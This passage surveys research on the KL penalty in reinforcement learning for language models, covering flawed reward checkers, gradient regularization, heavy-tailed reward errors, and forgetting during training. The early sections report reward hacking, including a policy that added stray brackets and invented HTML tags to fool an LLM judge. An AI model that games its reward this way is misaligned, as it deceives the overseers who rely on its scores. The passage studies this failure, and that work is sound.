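Programs that check answers also make mistakes. For example, a test suite may accept code that passes only the visible tests. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied such mistakes in a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and it can give any of 100 two-digit answers. For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer.

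The experimenters varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. They measured the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction was about 0.13 and the model's accuracy was 44%.

As a baseline, the closed-form optimum implies that the odds of a correct answer relative to an accepted wrong answer would not change, because both earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning would remove rejected answers without changing the proportions of the accepted ones, so the fraction of hacks among them would stay the same.

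Training without a penalty moved the hack fraction away from this baseline in both directions. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the hack fraction averaged 0.16 over ten runs, with a range of 0.02 to 0.56, and accuracy was 84%. The contrast was much larger with GRPO, where the hack fraction fell by 0.10 in the first case and rose by 0.66 in the second.

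The difference comes from the weights that all prompts share. Suppose the checker accepts 57 as the answer to one multiplication and rejects it everywhere else. Training on the other prompts makes 57 less likely on the first prompt too, because the weights are shared. If the checker accepts 57 on every prompt, training on each one instead makes 57 more likely on the others. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing the mistake no longer mattered.

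A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the filter baseline, which did harm in the one-prompt case. At β = 0.3, the hack fraction returned to its starting value and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. A perfect filter with the original hack fraction would have scored about 0.87, so roughly two-thirds of the loss came from restoring the hacks. The rest came from rejected answers that the penalty kept in the policy's output.

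By the same logic, the penalty should help when training amplifies a mistake, as GRPO did when all the prompts shared the mistake. We don't yet know which case is more common in large language models. The experimenters planted the mistakes themselves, and at the largest learning rates even mistakes limited to one prompt became more common. The experiment does show that training with a penalty can leave a model with more hacking than training without one.

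The choice of which checker mistakes to fix can also matter a lot. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. At the higher of two learning rates, removing the mistake shared by all prompts led to accuracy 38 points higher than removing scattered mistakes did.

### Moving the reference model, or flattening the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping, and that other methods can do better than the penalty. The paper starts from the idea that hacked rewards often form sharp peaks. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting, but give a slightly different version a low one. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, a sudden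 jump in the proxy reward is probably an error.

Gradient regularization steers training away from such peaks by penalizing the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the weights. In practice, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It then corrects the update using the difference between the two gradients, which indicates how quickly the slope is changing. The method uses no reference model, so it doesn't penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point.

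The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models on two tasks. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, scored by win rate against reference responses. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, scored by true accuracy regardless of whether a program or a language model supplied the reward in training.

| Task and training reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
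|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
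| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, the larger model started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with the KL penalty. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw the unpenalized policy add stray brackets and invented HTML tags to fool the judge. That policy's accuracy had peaked early in training, however, so final scores overstate the penalty's benefit over stopping at the right time. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's.

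The AlpacaFarm rows are a fairer test, because Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in every run, based on the win rate. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, the unpenalized runs should have done about as well, but the penalized runs did better by 4 to 9 points. This is evidence against the strict early-stopping account, but it isn't decisive. The researchers tried several values of β and reported the best, while the unpenalized runs had no β to tune. Early stopping can also miss the peak of a fast-moving run if the peak falls between two evaluations.

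They also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. On paper a reset does nothing that a smaller β could not. Each round multiplies the previous distribution by exp(r/β), so after i rounds the optimum is

$$\pi_i(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(i\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the optimum for the original reference model at strength β/i.

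In training, resetting the reference model usually worked better than keeping it fixed. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold judge, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters had a win rate of 62.2% with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. A model almost three times larger reached 68.5% with a fixed reference. Resets also helped that larger model and a small Qwen model, but not the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

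For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β did as well as resetting the reference model. A penalty that kept the original reference and used strength β/i in round i did better than a constant β, but it also fell short of the resets. In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The path of training therefore affects how much gold reward accompanies a given proxy reward, which Gao and colleagues could not have seen by varying only a constant penalty.

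Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to what happens late in each round. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles into a flatter region, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the responses the policy now produces. The next round starts from that policy. Their measurements show these changes happening together, and longer rounds worked better, as the explanation implies. The mathematical argument is weaker support because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete. Settling into a flat region also doesn't protect against a reward that is wrong throughout that region, such as one from a judge that consistently prefers longer answers.

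### When rare errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that for some reward errors a small KL divergence guarantees nothing about the proxy reward. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

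Suppose that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, and pick a very high reward t. The reference model produces responses above t with some tiny probability q(t). Now build a policy that produces such responses with probability c/t, for some fixed c, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. These responses are worth at least t each, so they add at least c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is approximately

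$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

The first factor shrinks as t grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero. With a light tail such as q(t) = exp(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as t, so the divergence is about c.

The following figures, calculated for c = 10, show the difference:

| Reward level t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if q(t) = 1/t³ | KL if q(t) = exp(−t) |
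|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In every row the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail, a policy can get this gain with almost no penalty by hacking very rarely and getting a very high proxy reward each time. A large enough c makes the gain as large as one likes.

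Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. If the true value V is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward and a KL divergence near zero, but no more true value than the reference model. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist in this case, because the constant Z is infinite at every β.

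The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalized run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller does. Once the average reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its hacks more extreme, and stay within the target by giving up some quality elsewhere.

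They also have a positive result: if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make the true value at the optimum arbitrarily high. Independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that gives confident prose higher scores makes errors that depend on the response's content.

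They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

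A bounded reward rules out this failure, which is one argument for the caps and sigmoids that Fu and colleagues recommend. But policies can still hack a bounded reward, as they did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where the judge's maximum score was 9. Heavy tails are therefore one way a KL penalty can fail, but probably not the cause of most failures seen so far.

### Would another divergence do better?

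Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the probability ratio, while the KL divergence depends on its logarithm, so the chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy makes a very rare response common. In the three heavy-tailed cases in the table above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, 1 million and 100 million, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

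Their case starts from a definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. Hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. A reasonable proxy can therefore be very wrong about behavior that the base policy rarely shows.

It also leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy can then be split into ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of that error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

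$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

If the proxy gain is larger than the term subtracted from it, the true reward must have improved. A better proxy has a higher ρ and needs a smaller penalty. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ² standard deviations, so exploiting rare, enormous rewards no longer works as long as the proxy's variance is finite. The inequality doesn't assume independence, but the developer needs a rough estimate of ρ, which requires true rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses.

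Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. They also made the penalty compare the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes there, rather than just the actions it chooses in each situation. This matters in traffic control, where small changes in how cars drive can lead to very different traffic. Penalties of this kind gave a higher true reward in all four settings. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version and often reached a higher true reward.

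The chi-squared penalty is better than KL at blocking rare exploits, but for the same reason it makes rare insights harder to learn. In the worked example from the previous section, moving all the probability to the common correct answer, which started at 0.20, gives a chi-squared divergence of 4. Moving it to the rare correct answer, which started at 0.001, gives 999. The penalty for the rare answer is therefore about 250 times the penalty for the common one, compared with about four times under KL.

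## Does the penalty prevent forgetting during reinforcement learning?

At the strengths developers normally use, the penalty seems to prevent little forgetting, mainly because models forget little during reinforcement learning even without it. Models that stay close to the reference model do tend to forget less, but the best-known evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning runs that had no penalty, so it doesn't show that the penalty prevents forgetting.

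### Low drift goes with low forgetting

*RL's Razor* fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. It also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether the model could still open and close drawers. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Across all the language-model runs, including both reinforcement learning and SFT, a quadratic function of the forward KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence was measured on prompts from the new task, so predicting forgetting required no data from the old tasks.

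Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the researchers also built a toy task, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and names any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, it can correctly answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate, just as many different responses can solve a math problem. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, in which it identifies the type of clothing in a picture. The researchers then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

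SFT requires choosing which correct answers to teach, so the experiment used three sets of labels. The first labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second randomly used 0 or 4 for each even digit and 1 or 5 for each odd one. The third, the "oracle" labels, came from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the network's starting predictions. That distribution removes the wrong digits and keeps the relative odds of the correct ones.

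Suppose that, given a 4, the starting network assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd digit. The oracle distribution assigns 0.2 to each even digit, and its reverse KL from the starting network is 0.1 nats. Always answering 0 is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is 1.7 nats.

Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence (R² = 0.96). SFT on the oracle labels gave the best trade-off, better than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels sampled from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting in the toy task therefore depended on the distribution the network learned and hardly at all on the training algorithm.

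The usual penalty is an estimate of reverse KL, which predicted forgetting in the toy task with an R² of 0.93, almost as well as forward KL. Measures of change in the weights or internal activations had an R² of at most 0.58. The toy experiments also included GRPO with a penalty of β = 0.1, but the paper does not discuss the penalty's effect.

### Removing the penalty changes little

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or solve Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a total. They measured the average drop on the two tasks a model wasn't trained on, along with a math benchmark and two safety benchmarks. GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) gave similar trade-offs between gains on the trained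 task and drops on the others, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

That exception may be more informative than the rest of the comparison, because it was the one setting with some forgetting for the penalty to reduce. In most of these settings GRPO caused almost no forgetting, so a penalty had almost nothing to prevent. With the penalty on, scores dropped by less than 1 point in ten of the twelve combinations of model and target. The two larger drops, 3.4 and 1.6 points, were for the Llama models on IFEval.

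Training on a long sequence of tasks is a harder test. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images on seven tasks in a row, including science questions, geometry problems and medical images. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, taught similar models new categories in stages. A 2-billion-parameter model learned 20 categories from the ImageNet-R dataset in each of ten stages, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned object detection in five stages on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each model was trained on at most five labeled images per category and never returned to earlier categories.

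| Study and measure | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues: average accuracy on all seven tasks at the end | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Lai and colleagues: POPE, answering after reasoning | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Lai and colleagues: POPE, answering directly | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Lou and colleagues: forgetting on ImageNet-R, in points | 20.0 ± 4.9 | 22.9 ± 4.4 |
| Lou and colleagues: forgetting on COCO, in points | 6.7 ± 2.7 | 8.2 ± 2.5 |

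The first row understates the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times before the runs converged. The 59.5% therefore reflects only the attempts that worked. A developer who could not keep restarting runs would have good reason to use the penalty, though more to keep training stable than to prevent forgetting.

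POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in a picture. The starting model scored 86.6% when it reasoned before answering. Training without a penalty lowered that score by 12 points, even though it had not targeted this ability, while training with the penalty did not lower it. But when the models answered directly, the one trained without a penalty did better. On two other general benchmarks, the differences were about 3 points or less. The POPE result could mean that the penalty preserved the model's way of reasoning about images, but it comes from one sequence of training runs with several restarts, so it is weak evidence either way.

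Lou and colleagues provide a better test because their models forgot a lot. SFT on the same ImageNet-R sequence forgot 39.8 points. The penalty's effect was smaller than the variation between runs with different category orders. Still, forgetting was lower and final accuracy slightly higher with the penalty on both datasets, and again in a comparison using their own improved version of GRPO. The penalty plausibly has a small benefit, but it accounts for little of the gap between GRPO and SFT.

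### Training on the model's own responses

Something other than the penalty must account for most of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in reducing forgetting. The leading explanation is that the policy learns from responses it has just generated. Another possibility is GRPO's advantage estimate, which compares each response's reward with the group average and is negative for poor responses.

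*RL's Razor* separated these factors on the chemistry task by testing two more algorithms. One samples from the current policy and imitates the correct responses, with no negative examples. The other learns from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses that other models wrote. The first behaved like GRPO, and the second behaved like SFT even though it used negative examples.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that has no advantage estimate. On Countdown, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 11.9 points with REINFORCE and 10.4 with SFT. Its average on the other tasks rose by 0.1 points with REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 with SFT. Because the two gains on Countdown are close, slower learning can't explain the difference in forgetting. The advantage estimate may still reduce forgetting in some cases. On IFEval, the larger Llama model gained about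 18 points with either reinforcement learning algorithm but lost 7.7 points elsewhere with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

The responses also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, which samples five responses per prompt from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two passes. In one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, but only 0.3 with GRPO.

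This is surprising given the toy task, where oracle labels beat reinforcement learning. Self-SFT draws its data from the language-model equivalent of those labels, because sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution nearest to that model. The results probably differ because a few long responses per prompt represent a distribution very poorly. The model can memorize those responses and end up far from the distribution that produced them. The measured drift fits this explanation, with a forward KL of 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO.

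Sampling new responses at the start of each pass prevented most of the forgetting. This method, Iterative-SFT, matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU with mild forgetting or none. It used neither a KL penalty nor negative examples. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without sampling at every step.

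To explain why fresh samples should keep the policy close to where it began, *RL's Razor* describes each update as two steps. The first keeps only the successful samples, which gives the always-correct distribution nearest to the current policy. The second uses the gradient to move the policy toward that distribution. The paper proves that repeating these steps leads to the accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, provided that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family and each update fits its target almost exactly. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't meet the first condition.

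Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to reach that minimum in practice. In the toy task, the oracle labels beat it, which would have been impossible if it had reached the minimum. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, the model usually dropped one of two equally rewarded answers, and it also ended further from where it started than necessary. Training on fresh samples makes large drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

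### The selective-update account

Lai and colleagues argue instead that reinforcement learning mostly updates the model on examples within its competence, and so avoids the damaging changes that SFT makes when it forces the model to imitate answers it could not have produced. In GRPO, if all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, they get the same reward, so the prompt doesn't change the weights except through any penalty.

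An earlier version of their paper formalized this idea by measuring an update's risk to old tasks with Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. Under certain assumptions, the expected risk from a reinforcement learning update is approximately the SFT risk times the variance of the reward. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 and is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

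The theorem doesn't fit GRPO well, because GRPO's scaling of rewards within each group cancels the variance factor whenever the group contains both correct and incorrect responses. REINFORCE without a baseline also lacks that factor, so it keeps reinforcing correct responses on prompts the model always solves. It still usually forgot little. The 2026 revision instead presents selective updating as an empirical finding.

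Selective updating overlaps with the on-policy explanation, because a policy that learns only from its own successes can't learn from a prompt it never solves. But Self-SFT also trains only on prompts that the starting model solved, and it caused severe forgetting, so choosing manageable examples is not enough to prevent forgetting. The on-policy explanation is better supported, although selective updating may be part of how on-policy training reduces forgetting.

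### Two behaviors in one model

The on-policy account seems puzzling because one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more than SFT. The forward KL in SFT should favor covering everything, whereas the reverse KL in penalized reinforcement learning should favor concentrating on one region.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show how reverse KL can cause less forgetting than forward KL. The target is a mixture of two bell curves, an old behavior centered at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new one centered at 3.5 with 25%. If the policy is a single bell curve near the old behavior, learning the new one means moving or stretching the whole curve, and forward KL causes less forgetting, as expected. By the time the policy covers 90% of the new behavior, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behavior under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

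If the policy instead has two bell curves, one near the old behavior and a spare one at 0.5, reverse KL moves the spare curve toward the new behavior and leaves the old curve mostly unchanged. Forward KL first stretches the spare curve and then takes probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Language models presumably resemble the two-curve case, since they already have many distinct behaviors. But reverse KL's advantage has limits, because reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new behavior further from the spare curve.

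Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behavior, and suppose that it already represents both behaviors perfectly, so that only w can change. If the two behaviors don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data alone is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,q_w)=\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

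which is smallest at w = 0. SFT therefore removes the old behavior completely, even though the model has nothing left to learn about the new one. If a fraction of the training data shows the old behavior, w settles at that fraction.

For reverse KL, suppose that the target gives the old behavior a share a. The loss is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_w\,\|\,p_a)=w\log\frac{w}{a}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

and its minimum is at w = a, so the old behavior keeps its intended share. They also ask whether training distorts the old behavior while keeping its share. For two bell curves of the same shape whose centers are δ standard deviations apart, the pull on an already correct old curve shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8). This factor is 0.14 at a separation of 4 and 0.0003 at a separation of 8. New behavior that is very different from the old therefore interferes with it less.

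The guarantee depends on the target already including the old behavior. In penalized reinforcement learning, the target includes it because of the reference model, so the theory gives the penalty an important role. But the penalty's effect is weak at common values of β. At β = 0.05, if the old behavior earns 1 point less than the new one on a training prompt, the closed-form optimum cuts its odds by a factor of about 500 million. At β = 0, the reward alone gives no reason to keep it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that TTT-Discover, a recent method whose objective favors the highest-reward responses, can also lose the old behavior entirely if its KL penalty is too weak.

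The theory therefore can't explain why GRPO forgets so little without a penalty. It treats old and new behavior as competing responses in a single distribution, but a language model usually shows them on different prompts. A model learning Countdown earns no reward for getting worse at general knowledge. Whether it gets worse depends on how training on one set of prompts changes its responses to another through shared weights, and the theory leaves this out.

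They do identify a practical risk in sampling. If w is already small, a batch of the policy's own responses may contain no examples of the old behavior, and the update then uses only examples of the new behavior. Mixing in some examples of the old behavior, with appropriate weights, prevents this without changing the optimum.

### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

Drift can predict forgetting well even if reducing drift with a penalty does little to prevent forgetting. The runs in *RL's Razor* differed in learning rate, batch size, number of passes and source of data. A high learning rate or stale data can increase both drift and forgetting, so the two would rise together even if drift did not cause the forgetting. A penalty might then reduce the drift but leave the other effects of those choices in place.

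Forward KL also predicts forgetting less reliably outside the original experiments. Across 18 combinations of model, method and target task, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two (R² = 0.27). GRPO always drifted less and forgot less than both Self-SFT and ordinary SFT. But in four of the six comparisons between the two SFT methods, the one that drifted further forgot less.

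Part of the problem is that KL divergences from different tasks aren't comparable. GRPO on Countdown moved the small Llama model by a KL of 70.6 with no loss elsewhere. Self-SFT on MMLU moved the small Qwen model by only 3.0, yet the model lost 14 points. A developer therefore could not set one KL limit that is safe for every task.

There is nonetheless some evidence that drift itself matters. The toy experiment changed drift deliberately, through the choice of labels, and forgetting changed as predicted. Lou and colleagues did something similar with image models. They noticed that drift, meaning how much more likely a response had become since the previous task, could differ greatly among correct responses to the same prompt. They then tested two changes to GRPO for groups in which every response was correct. Rewarding only the responses with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding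 only those with above-average drift increased it. Ordinary GRPO makes no reward-driven update on such groups, so comparing the two altered versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original.

They then built this preference into the reward:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{task}}+0.5\,\exp(-20\,\bar D)$$

Here D̄ is the average log-ratio per token between the current policy and the policy from the end of the previous task, with negative values set to zero. A correct response that stays close to the earlier policy earns up to half a point more than a correct response far from it. On ImageNet-R, this bonus cut forgetting from 20.0 to 8.4 points and raised final accuracy on all categories from 74.7% to 82.6%.

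This is a much larger effect than that of the ordinary penalty. Lou and colleagues argue that a penalty in the loss limits the size of the update but can't favor one correct response over another. That seems overstated, since the correct reverse-KL gradient also pushes harder against responses whose probability has risen more. The bonus's greater strength is probably an important part of the difference. At an average drift of 0.05 nats per token, the bonus falls by 0.32, while a standard penalty at β = 0.04 would be about 0.002 per token. GRPO's scaling also magnifies the bonus when all the responses have the same task reward.

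Forgetting also depended on the choice of reference model. With the full method, which also smooths the reward scaling between tasks, forgetting was 4.7 points when the penalty measured drift from the previous task's policy and 9.4 when it measured drift from the original pretrained model. The original model lacks the abilities the policy acquired in earlier stages, so staying close to it is a poor way to preserve them.

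*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that a purpose-built penalty can preserve abilities if it is strong enough. In its tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small β let math ability decline, while a large one limited how well the model learned to chat. The final setting was β = 1. These β values aren't directly comparable to those for the standard penalty, which is different, but the trade-off shows that the penalty affected retention.

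Output probabilities may also miss some of the damage. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared how reinforcement learning and SFT affected a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its original circuits and forgot less. The paper argues that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. But the SFT model also learned the new task faster, so part of the difference could reflect how much each model had learned. *RL's Razor* says that nobody has yet explained the mechanism by which a larger KL on the new task would harm old abilities.

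### What a decisive test would compare

To test decisively whether the penalty prevents forgetting, experimenters would need a task sequence, like those of Lou and colleagues, on which reinforcement learning without the penalty causes substantial forgetting. They would train at several values of β, from zero to well above the usual range, with a correct gradient estimator and enough random seeds to detect a difference of 2 or 3 points. At regular checkpoints they would record the target gain, the KL divergence on the new task and the loss on old tasks.

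Penalized and unpenalized runs should be compared at checkpoints with the same target gain. If the penalized runs have a lower KL and less forgetting, the penalty is protecting old abilities. If they have a lower KL but forget just as much, the penalty is removing drift that doesn't cause forgetting. If the KL and the forgetting are both unchanged, the penalty has only slowed training. Chen and colleagues report KL divergences for GRPO only with the penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether the penalty failed to reduce drift or reduced it without reducing forgetting.

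The same experiment should vary the age of the training responses, with and without the penalty. If the on-policy account is right, the penalty should matter more as the responses get older, because fresh sampling no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point. In SFT, where the responses are fixed, *Towards Continual Learning* found no reliable benefit from a reverse-KL penalty, which suggests that a penalty can't simply replace fresh data.

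## Does it matter which prompts the penalty is measured on?

The choice of prompts probably matters a great deal. Training code computes the penalty on prompts from the training set, but forgetting occurs on other prompts. When a model is trained on math, the penalty rises as its answers to math problems change, even though training is meant to change them, but doesn't rise if its French translations get worse.

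The penalty can still protect French indirectly. Both abilities depend on the same weights, so keeping the math answers close to the reference model's limits how the weights can change. But suppose two updates each shift the math answers by 0.1 nats, while one shifts the translations by 0.01 nats and the other by 5. The penalty, measured only on math, is the same for both. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a KL term computed on the current task therefore can't guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge.

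Divergence on the training prompts can still help predict forgetting, as it did in *RL's Razor*, but not reliably. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between divergence and forgetting on two training datasets, using a Qwen and a Llama model. On one dataset, runs with a larger KL divergence tended to show more forgetting. On the other, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each comparison had only six data points, so this is weak evidence.

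### What happened with InstructGPT

OpenAI ran into the problem in 2022 while developing InstructGPT. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 distinct prompts and a KL penalty with β = 0.02. Early versions got worse at public benchmarks, including SQuADv2 (answering questions about a passage) and DROP (reasoning over the facts in a paragraph).

The developers tried two repairs on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, with the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference. The regressions remained, and the reward fell significantly. They also mixed in pretraining data by adding the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on text from GPT-3's pretraining set to each update. Giving that text enough weight reversed the regressions on both benchmarks.

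The table shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers. Each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | GPT-3 | RLHF with KL penalty | RLHF with KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 175 billion | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

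The repair was less complete when the prompts had no worked examples. On DROP, the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. The developers used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

The sweep is good evidence that a stronger penalty on the training prompts couldn't preserve the model's abilities, but reinforcement learning started from models that had already gone through SFT. Some abilities may have been lost by then, and the penalty would have had to restore those as well as preserve the rest. The successful repair also changed both the text and the loss function, so we can't attribute its success to the text alone.

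The KL penalty remained useful for other purposes. Even with pretraining text mixed into training, human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

### Reinforcement learning on less familiar tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly that the penalty fails because of the prompts it is measured on. They first argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. For example, Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before the model they trained, so its pretraining data may have included similar material, making that material easier to retain.

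Luo and colleagues' own benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks that combine images and text, all from datasets released in 2025. The model learns, in order, to answer questions about medical images, find the shortest route on a map, solve geometry problems, assemble visual puzzles and read financial charts. They chose tasks on which the starting model did poorly and gave the correct answers low probability. They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the sequence without returning to earlier tasks.

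In each pair in the table, the first number is the average accuracy measured right after the model learned each task, and the second is the average accuracy on all five tasks at the end. GSPO, which is related to GRPO, has no KL penalty, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

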